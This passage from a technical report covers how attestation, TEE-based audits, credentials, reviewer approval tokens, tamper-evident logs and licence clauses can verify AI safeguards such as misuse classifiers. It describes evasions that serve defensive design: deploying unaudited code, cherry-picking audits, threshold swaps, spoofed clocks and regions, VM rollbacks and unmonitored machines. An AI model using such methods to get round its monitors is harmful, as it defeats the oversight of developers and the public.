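5. The verifier checks the build certificate. The signature must lead back to the hardware maker, the builder's own measurement must match its public release, and the signed data must be the hash of $d_{\text{build}}$.
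6. The verifier checks the audit certificate in the same way.
7. The verifier confirms that both certificates contain the same $h_S$ and $h_C$, and that $m_B$ equals $m$.

A vendor that audits a clean version of its code but deploys another will fail at the last step. The source hashes will differ if it built the deployed version with the builder, and the running measurement won't match $m_B$ if it built that version elsewhere.

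The verifier no longer has to trust the vendor, but it still has to trust the chip maker, the compiler inside the builder and the testing tools inside the auditor. If the compiler inserted a backdoor, the certificate would still be valid. The builder and auditor must therefore be public, even though the vendor's code is not.

Physical attacks are also a concern. Imamura cites researchers who extracted signing keys from current TEEs with equipment costing less than \$1,000, and recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host the builder and the auditor. In the licensing example, neutral hosting protects the certificates but not the fourth step, where the evidence comes from a machine in the operator's building.

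Imamura built only a small part of this design. The prototype checks a Python script's syntax and scans the script for common security mistakes with a tool called Bandit. Both checks run inside Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects one program instead of a whole virtual machine. The certificate contains the results and the script's hash. The prototype shows that a TEE can issue such a certificate, but it doesn't test a safety classifier, and it has no running service to match the certificate against.

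Imamura sketches a version for language models. It is closer to what a safeguard needs, because a classifier's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. The auditor runs a benchmark on the weights file, and no builder is needed because weights are not compiled. An open-source server then hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to its attestation, so a verifier can look for a certificate with the same hash.

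### Safety benchmarks inside a TEE

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran AI benchmarks inside a TEE. They assume that the model's owner won't share its weights, that the auditor won't show the test data to the model's owner, and that neither trusts the machine's owner.

The TEE starts up, creates an encryption key and attests to it. The owner and the auditor check that attestation, encrypt their files and upload them. The TEE runs the audit in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and releases one overall result. It then publishes an attestation that binds the hashes of the model and the audit to that result. In the paper's pseudocode, the signing step receives only the two hashes, so anyone who implements it should include the result as well.

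When the owner later offers the model to users, the serving TEE downloads the certificate, hashes the model it receives and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the one in the certificate. Users also get a signed statement with each answer, as in Proof-of-Guardrail, but this statement includes the model's audit score.

The team tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, XSum tests summarisation, and the team used ToxicChat to check how often the model's own answers were toxic. To save memory, the team quantised the model, storing each weight in only four bits. The quantised model in the enclave got 51.4% of the MMLU questions right, compared with 58.9% for the higher-precision version on an ordinary graphics processor. It gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the ToxicChat prompts, compared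 with 2.6% for the higher-precision version, a difference of one answer in 500.

Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) cost \$5.80 in the enclave, \$2.61 on an ordinary server with the same number of processor cores, and \$0.12 on the graphics processor. By the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's summary gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary server. The enclave processes 1.84 tokens a second, so the same work takes about 15 hours, compared with eight minutes on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses graphics processors with TEE support to reduce the overhead to about five times.

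The design also lets the owner quantise a model inside a TEE, test the smaller version and serve the full one. A certificate proves that the smaller model came from the larger one, and users accept its test results as an approximation of the larger model's. The gap on MMLU is a reason for caution, although a difference in context length also contributed to it. Testing the version that will run is safer, because quantising a classifier can move a request's score from 0.81 to 0.79, which changes the decision from block to allow if the threshold is 0.8.

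### Cheaper certificates and proofs without trusted hardware

The system in *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) runs a short script inside SGX that reads a model and a test set, hashes both as it reads them, computes the accuracy and signs the hashes together with the result. Producing the certificate added at most 0.35% to the running time in tests on small models, with at most 14.7 million parameters. Verifiers have to trust Intel for the signature and an outside body to certify that the test set is good.

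Some of the same researchers extended this to language models. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Its evaluation certificate contains hashes of the model, test set, score and tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), along with the graphics processor's own attestation. With the test set in protected memory, a full MMLU run on Llama-3.1-8B took 7.93 minutes instead of 7.73.

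Large test sets may have to stay on disk, where the machine's owner could change a record after the system had hashed the file. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record, together with its position, when the test uses it. It combines these hashes by multiplication, so the order of reading doesn't matter. Hashing records this way raised the overhead to as much as 11.24% on MMLU. The overhead figures compare PAL\*M with a machine already running TDX, so they leave out the overhead of TDX.

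Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs, and they don't need trusted hardware. A verifier checks the mathematics instead of a chip maker's signature, so attacking the hardware doesn't help an operator forge a proof, even on a machine they own. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used these proofs to show that a model with a given weights hash produced given answers on a test set.

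The difficulty is the computing time and storage that proofs require. Proving a single token from a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and needed a 219 GB key file. At that rate, a test of 299 examples with one-token answers would take almost ten days on one machine, and Llama Guard 3 is 32,000 times larger than that model. In 2026, Imamura still considered general-purpose proof systems impractical for heavy audits. Proofs are practical for a very small classifier, since a network with 3,600 parameters took 0.3 seconds per proof. A probe might be that small, but the proof would have to assume that the main model's activations were correct.

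| System | What it tested | Cost | Whom the verifier trusts for the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, quantised, without a graphics processor | 2.2 times an ordinary server, about 48 times a graphics processor | Amazon |
| Laminator (Duddu and colleagues) | Classifiers with up to 14.7 million parameters | At most 0.35% more time than the same job in SGX | Intel |
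| PAL\*M (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | Three language models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.13% to 11.24% more time than the same job in TDX | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Zero-knowledge evaluation (South and colleagues) | A language model with 250,000 parameters | About 46 minutes per token | No hardware maker, only the proof system and its setup |

Of the four approaches, only PAL\*M's looks practical for a safeguard of realistic size. All four leave the verifier to decide whether the test set is any good.

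### Which digests have to match

Suppose a test set $T$ contains 3,000 prohibited requests for fraudulent messages, plus some permitted ones, and the classifier lets 24 of the prohibited ones through at a threshold of 0.8. It has missed 0.8% of them, so the developer can say that "this classifier at this threshold missed at most 1% of test set $T$". (The 95% upper bound for fresh requests from the same source is slightly higher, at about 1.1%.) For this statement to apply to the operator's service, the following have to match:

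| Item | In the test certificate | What it must equal |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights and tokenizer | Hashes of the files the test loaded | Hashes that the measured server records as it loads them |
| Policy text, if the classifier reads one | Hash of the text | Hash of the text in use |
| Threshold, blocking action and numerical precision | Hash of the settings | Hash of the settings in use |
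| Scoring and routing code | Source hash $h_S$ and build settings hash $h_C$ | The same two hashes in a build certificate whose $m_B$ equals the running measurement |
| Test set $T$, with its labels | Hash of the set | Hash named in the licence |
| Test program | Its measurement | Measurement of its public release |

If the classifier reads the main model's activations, the main model's weights belong in the table too.

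PAL\*M's evaluation certificate has no separate field for the classifier's settings, such as its threshold, so a developer would have to add one or fix the threshold inside the measured test program. Otherwise, someone could test a classifier at 0.6 and run it at 0.8, where it misses more, and every hash in the certificate would still match. If the certificate listed the miss rate at several thresholds, the operator could switch between them without a new test.

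The certificate should also report the false-block rate on $T$'s permitted requests, since a classifier that blocks everything misses nothing.

The test program should send $T$ through the service's ordinary address instead of calling the classifier directly, so that the routing code handles every test request. The service could still have a second endpoint that doesn't use the classifier.

In the licensing example, the key service can make all these comparisons before it releases the key to the model.

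### Showing only the good results

Imamura points out that a vendor can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. A classifier that misses 1% of prohibited requests has about a 5% chance of catching all of them in a test of 299. If the vendor runs 20 such tests with different examples, there is about a 64% chance that at least one comes out perfect, and the certificate for that test would be genuine.

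Imamura replies that the relying party should prescribe the audit instead of accepting whatever the vendor presents. The licence would name the hash of $T$, the measurement of the test program and the threshold before anyone runs the test. If the classifier's output is partly random, the licence should also fix the random seed, or the vendor could repeat the test until the classifier passed by chance.

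Prescribing the test $T$ works well against a vendor picking a convenient one, but the vendor can still run version after version of its classifier through $T$ and deploy the one that passes. That version may pass because it is better, or because of luck or overfitting to $T$. Publishing every official result in a log would help distinguish these cases, but a vendor with its own copy of $T$ can test versions privately first, and the log won't include those failures.

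### Who gets to see the test set

A vendor with a copy of $T$ can also train on it. The classifier may then block all 3,000 examples because it has memorised them, and a certificate that it missed none would still be true. PAL\*M can attest to which dataset a model was trained on, so in principle an attested program could search that dataset for items from $T$. But an exact search would miss paraphrases, and a loose one would flag many innocent matches because scam letters resemble each other.

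The alternative is to keep $T$ secret. Schnabl and colleagues do this by having the auditor encrypt the test data for the TEE, so the model's owner never sees it. South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could keep private benchmarks as a gold standard, but they warn that results on private data are "information-free in a vacuum". Outsiders would know that the classifier missed 24 items in a set with a certain hash, but not whether the items were difficult, whether the labels were right or whether any were in Swahili.

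Somebody therefore has to keep the secret set, and everyone else has to trust that keeper to choose good examples and not leak them to a favoured vendor. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, so at least two parties have looked at it. The hash prevents the keeper from quietly swapping the set later. The keeper could also publish $T$ after retiring it, so that anyone could check it against the hash and judge how demanding the tests behind the old certificates were.

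### What happens after an update

If the developer retrains the classifier, edits its policy text or sets a threshold that the test didn't cover, the hashes change and the certificate no longer applies. It shouldn't apply, since nobody has tested the new version, but safeguards change often. Anthropic revised the classifiers for Fable 5 at least twice in 2026. An operator that must always have a valid certificate would have to delay each improvement, including urgent fixes for a known attack, until the new test was finished.

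Running the tests takes little computing time. PAL\*M's MMLU runs on Llama-3.1-8B took less than nine minutes, even with the test set on disk. Supplying unseen examples is harder. Each time a vendor submits an update and gets back a score on the same secret set, it learns whether its last change helped on those examples. After enough updates, the vendor will have tuned the classifier to that set without ever seeing it, so whoever holds the set has to keep writing new examples.

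Certificates can also fail when the safeguard hasn't changed. If researchers find a flaw in a TEE, its maker withdraws trust in the affected firmware, and every certificate issued under that firmware stops verifying. Somebody then has to repeat the build and audit it again on repaired machines. Imamura notes that unless the build is exactly reproducible, the new program may have a different measurement, and the operator would then have to redeploy it.

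Conversely, a certificate can stay valid after something relevant has changed. A program may load a shared library from the machine it runs on, and an update to that library can alter the program's behaviour without altering $m_B$. The machine's own attestation has to cover such libraries separately.

The certificates also contain no nonce, because they record a finished computation rather than the state of a machine at a given moment. A two-year-old certificate therefore still verifies if the classifier is unchanged. The classifier would still miss the same 24 requests in $T$, but by then people would be writing different scams. The licence can require a fresh test by naming a new test set every six months, since an old certificate won't contain the new set's hash.

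## Adding outside facts: credentials, approvals and logs

Even a well-tested classifier can't tell a hired security tester from an intruder if both type the same request. The conversation can't establish who was hired, so the developer has to make the system require evidence before it answers. Measured software can check that evidence, which makes part of the term a system fact. The rest depends on whoever issued the evidence.

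### A signature from the system's owner

This approach suits Anthropic's ban on looking for vulnerabilities without the owner's authorisation. Suppose a bank hires a security firm to test one server from 1 to 14 March. The bank issues a token, a small signed file that lists the server's address, the dates, the permitted techniques and the firm's public key. Only the holder of the bank's private key can produce the signature, which anyone can check.

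When the firm asks the model to test the server, a program called the gate, which sits in front of the model, checks the bank's signature, the date and the target. It also has the firm sign a one-time number with the firm's own key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The gate still needs evidence that the key behind the bank's signature belongs to the server's owner. The bank can, for example, publish its public key in its domain's DNS records, which only someone who controls the domain can edit. If the model acts as an agent and connects to the server directly, the gate can also block its connections to every other address.

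With the gate in the measured image, attestation shows that the machine was running code that refuses to test a server without a valid token for it. It doesn't show that the bank agreed to the test. An engineer who can edit the domain's records may have no authority to approve one, and a bank that rents its server may need the cloud company's permission too. The check also works only if the request names a server. If a user pastes in source code without naming one, the gate has nothing to compare with the token, and the user can use the resulting exploit against any server.

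Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* takes a looser approach. To get permission for offensive work, a company's in-house red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. The company confirms this when it applies, before most of the tests exist, so Anthropic verifies the tester but relies on the tester's word that each test is authorised.

### Verified users

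Checking a person once is much easier than checking every job. Anthropic's programme relaxes its cybersecurity safeguards for approved users, in three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access, and must provide a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and writing exploits. Testing firms that apply for it must supply evidence in their own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability, though smaller firms can submit other documents. For Specialized Access, which covers critical systems such as power grids, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government.

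Organisations must also "attest" to their security controls, which here only means declaring them. Anthropic's console enforces some of the rules. For example, a workspace stays inactive until its API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach the model) meet the tier's requirements. Anthropic has only the organisation's declaration for background checks on staff.

In the licensing example, the developer could run a similar programme and issue a credential to each approved user. Attestation would then show that the gate applies the relaxed settings only to requests with a valid credential. It wouldn't show that the person typing is the one in the selfie, or that the current task is legitimate. In the upper two tiers, an organisation's administrator can also give other people access. The administrator may add only members of the team named in the application, but somebody has to trust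 the administrator to follow that rule. Similarly, in Anthropic's subscription plan for scientists, which is separate from these programmes, Anthropic verifies the head of a laboratory, who then adds the other researchers.

For biology, Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, and approval for security work does not lift the biology safeguards. OpenAI has a comparable programme for selected institutions, and considers their biosafety, security controls and intended use before letting its models give more detailed answers.

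A credential can accurately identify someone as a scientist without showing what their work is for. Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases and points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily.

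Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the cyber programme with banks' checks on their customers. Banks verify a customer's identity, learn what normal activity looks like so they can spot anything unusual, and watch high-risk customers more closely. Most of this requires continuing observation. Anthropic therefore requires participants to accept data retention, with some exemptions, and by default has people review automated flags. A developer whose model runs in an operator's TEE gets the identity check but can't watch what happens afterwards.

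A security firm can apply to Anthropic to use the relaxed safeguards for clients if its own staff write the prompts and review the results. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers prompt the model themselves, such as the operator's product in the licensing example.

### One set of weights, several sets of permissions

Verified access makes a measurement of the model's weights much less informative. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations apply for Mythos through the verification programmes. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. For security work, the same model therefore comes with at least four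 sets of permissions:

| Access | Security work it is meant for | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting alerts | Anyone |
| Mythos 5.2, Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | Approved organisations and individuals |
| Mythos 5.2, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Approved organisations, up to 75 users |
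| Mythos 5.2, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Approved organisations, up to 25 users |

A hash of the weights would be the same in all four rows, so a verifier who checked only the hash couldn't tell whether the machine would help a stranger write an exploit.

The safeguards also affect how capable the model appears. In the system card for the June versions of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had identical weights, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers didn't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8, a weaker model, where they did. Permissions can change over time too, as they did when Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the retrained classifier still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

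Measuring the safeguards as well as the weights helps, but may not be enough. If one server holds the settings for every tier and chooses between them by account, its launch measurement is the same for every user. What a user may do then depends on a list of accounts and tiers, which changes whenever an administrator adds a user. A verifier needs evidence about a particular response to find out which rules applied to it. A signed statement for each response, as in Proof-of-Guardrail, could include the tier.

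### Approving request 4,711

Credentials describe the user before the model answers. For high-stakes decisions, Anthropic requires a review after the model answers, by a qualified person with the authority to change the result. An approval gate can hold each recommendation until somebody signs for it.

Take the landlord's software again, and suppose that request 4,711 produces a recommendation to refuse a tenant. The gate computes a hash of the recommendation and sends the text to a reviewer. When the reviewer approves it, a key on the reviewer's device produces a signed token:

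$$\text{token} = \text{Sign}_{\text{reviewer}}\big(4711,\ \text{Hash}(\text{recommendation}),\ \text{approve},\ 10{:}02\big)$$

The gate checks the signature against its list of reviewers' keys, confirms that the hash matches the text it holds, and releases the refusal. Because the token includes the hash, the software can't get approval for one recommendation and act on another. The request number prevents anyone from using the same approval twice.

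If the gate is in the measured image and every refusal has to pass through it, attestation shows that the system was set up to release refusals only with a valid token. The token shows that someone who could use the key approved request 4,711 at 10:02, if the clock was right. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the person was qualified, read the recommendation or could have rejected it.

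Whether the reviewer was qualified depends on who the landlord gave keys to. A professional body could check a person's licence and sign a certificate for their key, and the gate could reject any key without a current certificate. But a licensed reviewer can still lend the key to an assistant, or leave the device unlocked so that a script can approve everything. Requiring a fingerprint for each signature makes the key harder to lend.

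Reading is harder to establish. The signature covers the whole recommendation, but the reviewer's screen may have shown a one-line summary and a green button. The log of approvals offers some indirect evidence. Suppose it contains 400 approvals from one key in an eight-hour shift:

$$\frac{8 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds}}{400} = 72 \text{ seconds per item}$$

That assumes no lunch and no breaks. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, 72 seconds is enough for about 290 words.

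That is plenty of time for a 40-word refund request. A ten-page tenancy file with 3,000 words takes 12.5 minutes to read, so one person could read at most 38 in the shift. If all 400 items were files like that, the reviewer approved at least 362 without reading them in full. At twice that reading speed, the number would still be at least 324.

The pattern justifies an audit, but it may have other explanations. The reviewer may have read some of the files the day before. Five people may have shared the key, which would allow six minutes per item, but then nobody could tell which qualified person was responsible for a decision. If the auditor rules out these explanations, the pattern becomes strong evidence of a breach.

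The average also doesn't show how much approval times varied. The same 72 seconds could come from 200 approvals that took 2 seconds each and 200 that took 142, so the log should record the time for each approval.

Planting mistakes is a better test than timing. The gate could mix 20 recommendations, each containing an obvious error, into the day's work and hold them back whatever the reviewer decides, so that they don't affect a real tenant. A reviewer with an even chance of spotting each error has only about a one-in-a-million chance of approving all 20, so somebody who does approve them all almost certainly isn't reviewing. Catching them shows that the reviewer is at least paying attention to that kind of error.

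As for authority, attestation can show that the software has a working "refuse" button and that a refused recommendation goes no further, but not whether the landlord punishes staff who press it. The landlord might also send a refused recommendation to one colleague after another until somebody approves it, which the log would show if it recorded refusals and resubmissions. A log with 400 approvals and no refusals could mean that the model was right every time or that the reviewer had no real choice.

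### Limits on equipment, accounts, rates and regions

Human approval can also change which terms apply. Anthropic's requirements for machinery don't cover commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment carries them out. Without that review, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model's output, must also enforce any limits on things like speed, force, temperature or dose.

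If a model controlling a drug pump requests 50 millilitres an hour, but the pump's controller has a ceiling of 10, the pump delivers no more than 10. The limit works whether the model made a mistake or somebody tricked it, so nobody has to interpret the request.

Attesting the model's server provides no evidence about the pump. If the controller has its own attestation hardware, a verifier can check its firmware and table of limits. The verifier still has to trust that the flow sensor is accurate and that nobody has wired the pump to bypass the controller. A rate below the ceiling can also be wrong for a particular patient.

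Limits on accounts, rates and regions are easy to program, and measured software can apply them exactly to whatever it counts:

| Limit | Term it serves | What attestation can show | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account per verified identity | No coordinating malicious activity across accounts | The gate refuses a second account for the same identity | Whether somebody is using another person's identity |
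| 100 requests an hour per account | No spam | The gate stops at 100 | Whether the first 100 were spam |
| Connections from listed countries only | No access that breaks the rules on supported regions | The gate rejects network addresses outside the list | Where the user is, since a relay in a listed country hides it |

These limits are weaker when the operator owns the machine, because the machine supplies some of the facts they depend on. The operator controls the network and can make a foreign user's request appear to come from a local address. A virtual machine may also get the time from its host, which would make both the hourly limit and the "10:02" on an approval unreliable. The operator might also restart the virtual machine from an old copy of its disk, on which the hour's count is still 20. To prevent the last two problems, the gate can get signed timestamps from an outside server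 and store its counts with somebody the operator doesn't control.

An operator could also run ten copies of the virtual machine, each with its own count, and so allow ten times as many requests. In the licensing example, the developer can prevent this by having its key service limit how many machines receive a key.

### Logs and their cost in privacy

Some violations show up only across many requests, so the gate needs to keep a log. To make tampering detectable, it can hash each new entry together with the previous hash, as TEEs do with their runtime registers, and send the latest hash to the developer every hour. If the operator later alters or deletes an entry that the hash covers, the log will no longer produce the hash the developer holds, so the developer can detect the change without seeing the entries.

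A measured analysis program can then read the log inside the TEE and release only its findings. It could look for 40 accounts that send nearly identical requests, or for 400 approvals from one key. If the accounts belong to verified users, the program can also check whether 40 different people registered them.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a fuller version in which classifiers scan every input and flagged data goes to another private AI system, which makes the moderation decision under its own privacy rules. To control access, the system could require a signature from an authorisation service or a zero-knowledge proof of age. Neither the service nor an auditor would then need to link users' identity documents to their conversations.

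Attestation can show which analysis program ran and, if the signed result includes the log's latest hash, which entries the program read. It doesn't show why people made the requests, and Tschantz and colleagues found that even a complete log is seldom enough to determine this. The operator can also block the report, because it controls the network. To address this, the developer could issue a key that lasts a day and renew it only after that day's report arrives. Measured software would shut the model down when the key expires.

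Even with all this in place, somebody has to decide what leaves the TEE. One yes or no per account per day reveals very little, but sending flagged messages to human reviewers reveals far more, mostly about innocent people. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.6, reviewers would read roughly five harmless messages for every prohibited one.

Evidence of outside facts is also sensitive. A testing authorisation, for example, reveals that a bank is testing a particular server for vulnerabilities. To check consent to phone tracking, the system has to identify the phone's owner, who may never have used the service. Replacing phone numbers with plain hashes gives little protection, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and a modern graphics processor can hash them all in seconds. The approval log also records the approver's activity minute by minute throughout the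 working day.

Anthropic plans to reduce one of these drawbacks with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations store the retained data in cloud infrastructure they control.

### The case for and against monitoring inside a TEE

Gloria Z argues that a society can both protect privacy and prevent misuse. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a company called Tinfoil already have private AI services built on TEEs, so companies have a commercial reason to maintain the hardware and the checks. Much the same procedure can let a user confirm that nobody can read their messages and an auditor confirm that a classifier scans them. An outside auditor could also use it to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance.

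One objection is that a program that reads every conversation and reports some of them is itself a surveillance system. A policy file determines what it reports, and an update could add "criticism of the operator". If the measurement covers that file, the update would change the measurement, but users would learn what had changed only if somebody compared the new file with the old one.

Gloria Z also describes several technical problems. A data centre's owner can start an unmonitored virtual machine that the monitored one can't detect. The timing and volume of traffic can identify users even when the contents are encrypted. Performance counters, which would help auditors work out what a chip has been doing, can also leak secrets. Anyone who controls a chip maker's signing keys could forge attestations without having the chip. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest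 problem, though some open chip designs have reached commercial products.

How serious these problems are depends on who might cheat. A government that wants to hide a training run has a strong reason to attack the chips, and it doesn't need to hide many of them. In Gloria Z's rough calculation, 1% of a data centre with 10,000 graphics processors could reach a proposed treaty's threshold in about 100 days. An operator under a commercial licence can also run an unmonitored machine, but it can't run the licensed model there without the key. The operator's physical access to the chips is still a weakness.

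A developer that serves the model only from its own cloud can monitor it directly. A developer that has licensed its weights to an operator could leave conversations unmonitored or demand to read them, but reading them would give up the privacy that made the arrangement attractive. For a clause against fraud, running a monitoring program inside the TEE seems better than either option, as long as the program reports findings instead of conversations and the operator's users know about it.

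## Writing the contract for what the system cannot check

Even if the operator runs the approved image, the tested classifier and a monitoring program inside the TEE, one of its employees can ask for a polite letter about account details, get it because the request looks routine, and send it to 2,000 people in a bank's name. Every component would have worked as designed, and the only protection against this use is the operator's promise not to do it. The licence therefore has to contain that promise and specify a consequence for breaking it.

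A licence for a model needs three kinds of clause. A *configuration clause* requires certain measurements to match. A *performance clause* sets a maximum miss rate on a named test and specifies when to retest. A *conduct clause* forbids an act even if the classifier allows it.

These clauses bind different companies. The operator runs the machine, so it makes the configuration promise. In the licensing example, the developer built the classifier, so a high miss rate is the developer's failure, and the developer should promise performance. If the operator brought its own classifier, the operator would make that promise instead. The conduct clause binds the operator, which then has to bind its users.

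### A short set of clauses

For the licensed deployment, the core of the contract might look like this, before a lawyer fits it to local law:

1. *Configuration.* The operator will run the model only on machines whose attestation matches Schedule 1. Schedule 1 lists the hashes of the machine image, the classifier's weights, its policy text and the settings file, which sets the threshold at 0.8.
2. *Performance.* The developer promises that this safeguard, on the test named in Schedule 2, lets through at most 30 of the 3,000 prohibited requests and blocks at most 10 of the 10,000 permitted ones. The developer will retest after every change to Schedule 1, and every six months on a new set from the independent body named in Schedule 2. If the safeguard fails, the developer will supply one that passes within 30 days.
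3. *Conduct.* The operator will not use the model to write fraudulent messages, or let others do so when it knows or should know of it, whether or not the safeguard allows the request. It will put the same ban in its terms for users.
4. *Meaning of results.* A matching attestation is evidence of compliance with clause 1 only. An allowed request is not permission, and a blocked request is not by itself a breach.
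5. *Changes.* The schedules change only when both parties sign a new version. To stop a known attack, the developer may replace the safeguard at once, but it must send the operator the new hashes the same day and the test results within 14 days.
6. *Breach.* A party will report a material breach within 72 hours of learning of it. The developer may withhold keys while a breach of clause 1 continues, or while it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of clause 3. Claims under clause 3 last for three years after the licence ends.

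Clause 2 gives counts because "1%" alone would leave the parties to argue about confidence bounds. The limit of thirty misses applies to one test, and the developer promises nothing about live traffic, where the users may be quite different.

The words "knows or should know" in clause 3 are a compromise. Without them, the operator would be in breach the first time a stranger used its service to write a scam, even if it could not see the message. If the clause covered only what the operator actually knew, the operator's safest policy would be to ignore complaints.

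### What a match, a pass and a block mean

Clause 4 deals with mistakes that are easy to make once a system produces tidy results. Attestation gives a clear yes or no every time a machine requests a key, while evidence about fraud is rare and messy. A compliance officer with a year of successful attestations on file may well report that the operator complied with the licence. If the contract describes a successful attestation as "evidence of compliance with this agreement", the operator can use that wording in its defence after sending the bank letters.

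An operator could also argue that the developer chose the classifier, knew its limits and so accepted whatever it let through. The performance clause makes this argument more tempting because it tolerates some misses. A safeguard that just meets the clause's limit lets through about ten of every 1,000 prohibited requests like those in the test. The contract therefore has to state that this tolerance limits the developer's liability for the classifier and does not permit any prohibited use by the operator.

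A licence should adopt Anthropic's rule that a block alone does not indicate a violation. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.8, about 500 of the 1,200 blocked requests were for permitted uses. A licence that let the developer terminate after 100 blocks would punish the operator mainly for having many users, and would give the operator a reason to press for a weaker classifier. Blocks can still justify a closer look, for instance when one account has 50 requests blocked in an afternoon.

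Updates can gradually change what the parties have agreed while the contract's wording stays the same. If the licence requires "the developer's current safeguard", each new version blocks something different. If it incorporates the developer's usage policy "as amended", the operator's promises change whenever the developer edits a web page. Anthropic, for example, states in its usage policy that it will keep updating the policy. Identifying the software by hash and the policy by dated version prevents this. But somebody then has to sign a new schedule for every improvement, so clause 5 makes an exception for urgent fixes.

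### The US government's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, recently wrote a standard contract clause for AI, GSAR 552.239-7001. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a rule change that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers, who sign and manage federal contracts, could use it immediately and had to use it from 19 October 2026. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. The narrower final clause applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

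The clause overrides a vendor's own policies and terms of service where they conflict. This includes "click-wrap" terms, which a customer accepts by clicking a button, and "browse-wrap" terms, which a website only links to. A usage policy that a vendor posts for all its customers is unlikely to prevail over a rule like this.

How much of a vendor's usage policy remains in force depends on which contract terms it conflicts with. The March draft also gave the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Wilson Sonsini concluded that this would probably make a vendor's own limits on lawful government uses ineffective. GSA substantially revised the clause in June after industry objected, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). If an agency's contract contains no such licence, a vendor's ban on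 tracking people, for example, doesn't contradict an express permission.

Other conflicts remain possible. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the final clause as reserving the government's right to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors. Anthropic's policy bans attempts to bypass its guardrails without prior authorisation. If an assessment includes such attempts, the government's right would seem to override the ban.

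Contractors must tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. They have seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases biased outputs, decreases safety guardrails or makes the model perform worse. Every update changes the hash, so a new hash doesn't show whether the guardrails got weaker, but a retest can. If the old version missed 24 of the 3,000 prohibited requests and the new one misses 60, the contractor has something to report. A contract with both a configuration clause and a performance clause can therefore require a retest when the hash changes and use the result to decide whether a notice is due.

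The contractor's main promise about the model's answers is weaker. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts. Because this promise is about how the contractor works, false answers from the model don't by themselves prove that the contractor broke it.

Anthropic's policy also allows contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the use restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities. The policy allows this only if Anthropic judges that the contractual restrictions and the applicable safeguards together are adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses, and it sets no test for "adequate".

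Nobody can tell from the public policy alone which uses a particular agency has agreed to avoid, because the agency's contract may permit something that the policy forbids to everyone else. If it does, the configuration has to change along with the contract, or the classifier will still block work the agency is permitted to do.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

The Wiley alert lists "subcontractor attestations" among the ways a contractor demonstrates compliance with the GSA clause. These are statements that a firm signs, and they have almost nothing in common with a report from a TEE except the name:

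| | Hardware attestation | Subcontractor attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A processor, with a key that its maker certifies | A person on behalf of a firm |
| What it covers | Hashes and settings of loaded software | Anything the firm is willing to state, including its conduct |
| How to check it | Verify the signature and compare the hashes | Ask for documents, or investigate |
| How it can be false | Somebody broke the hardware or stole a key | The signer was mistaken or lied |
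| What follows if it is false | Everyone stops trusting the affected machines | The firm may face a legal claim |

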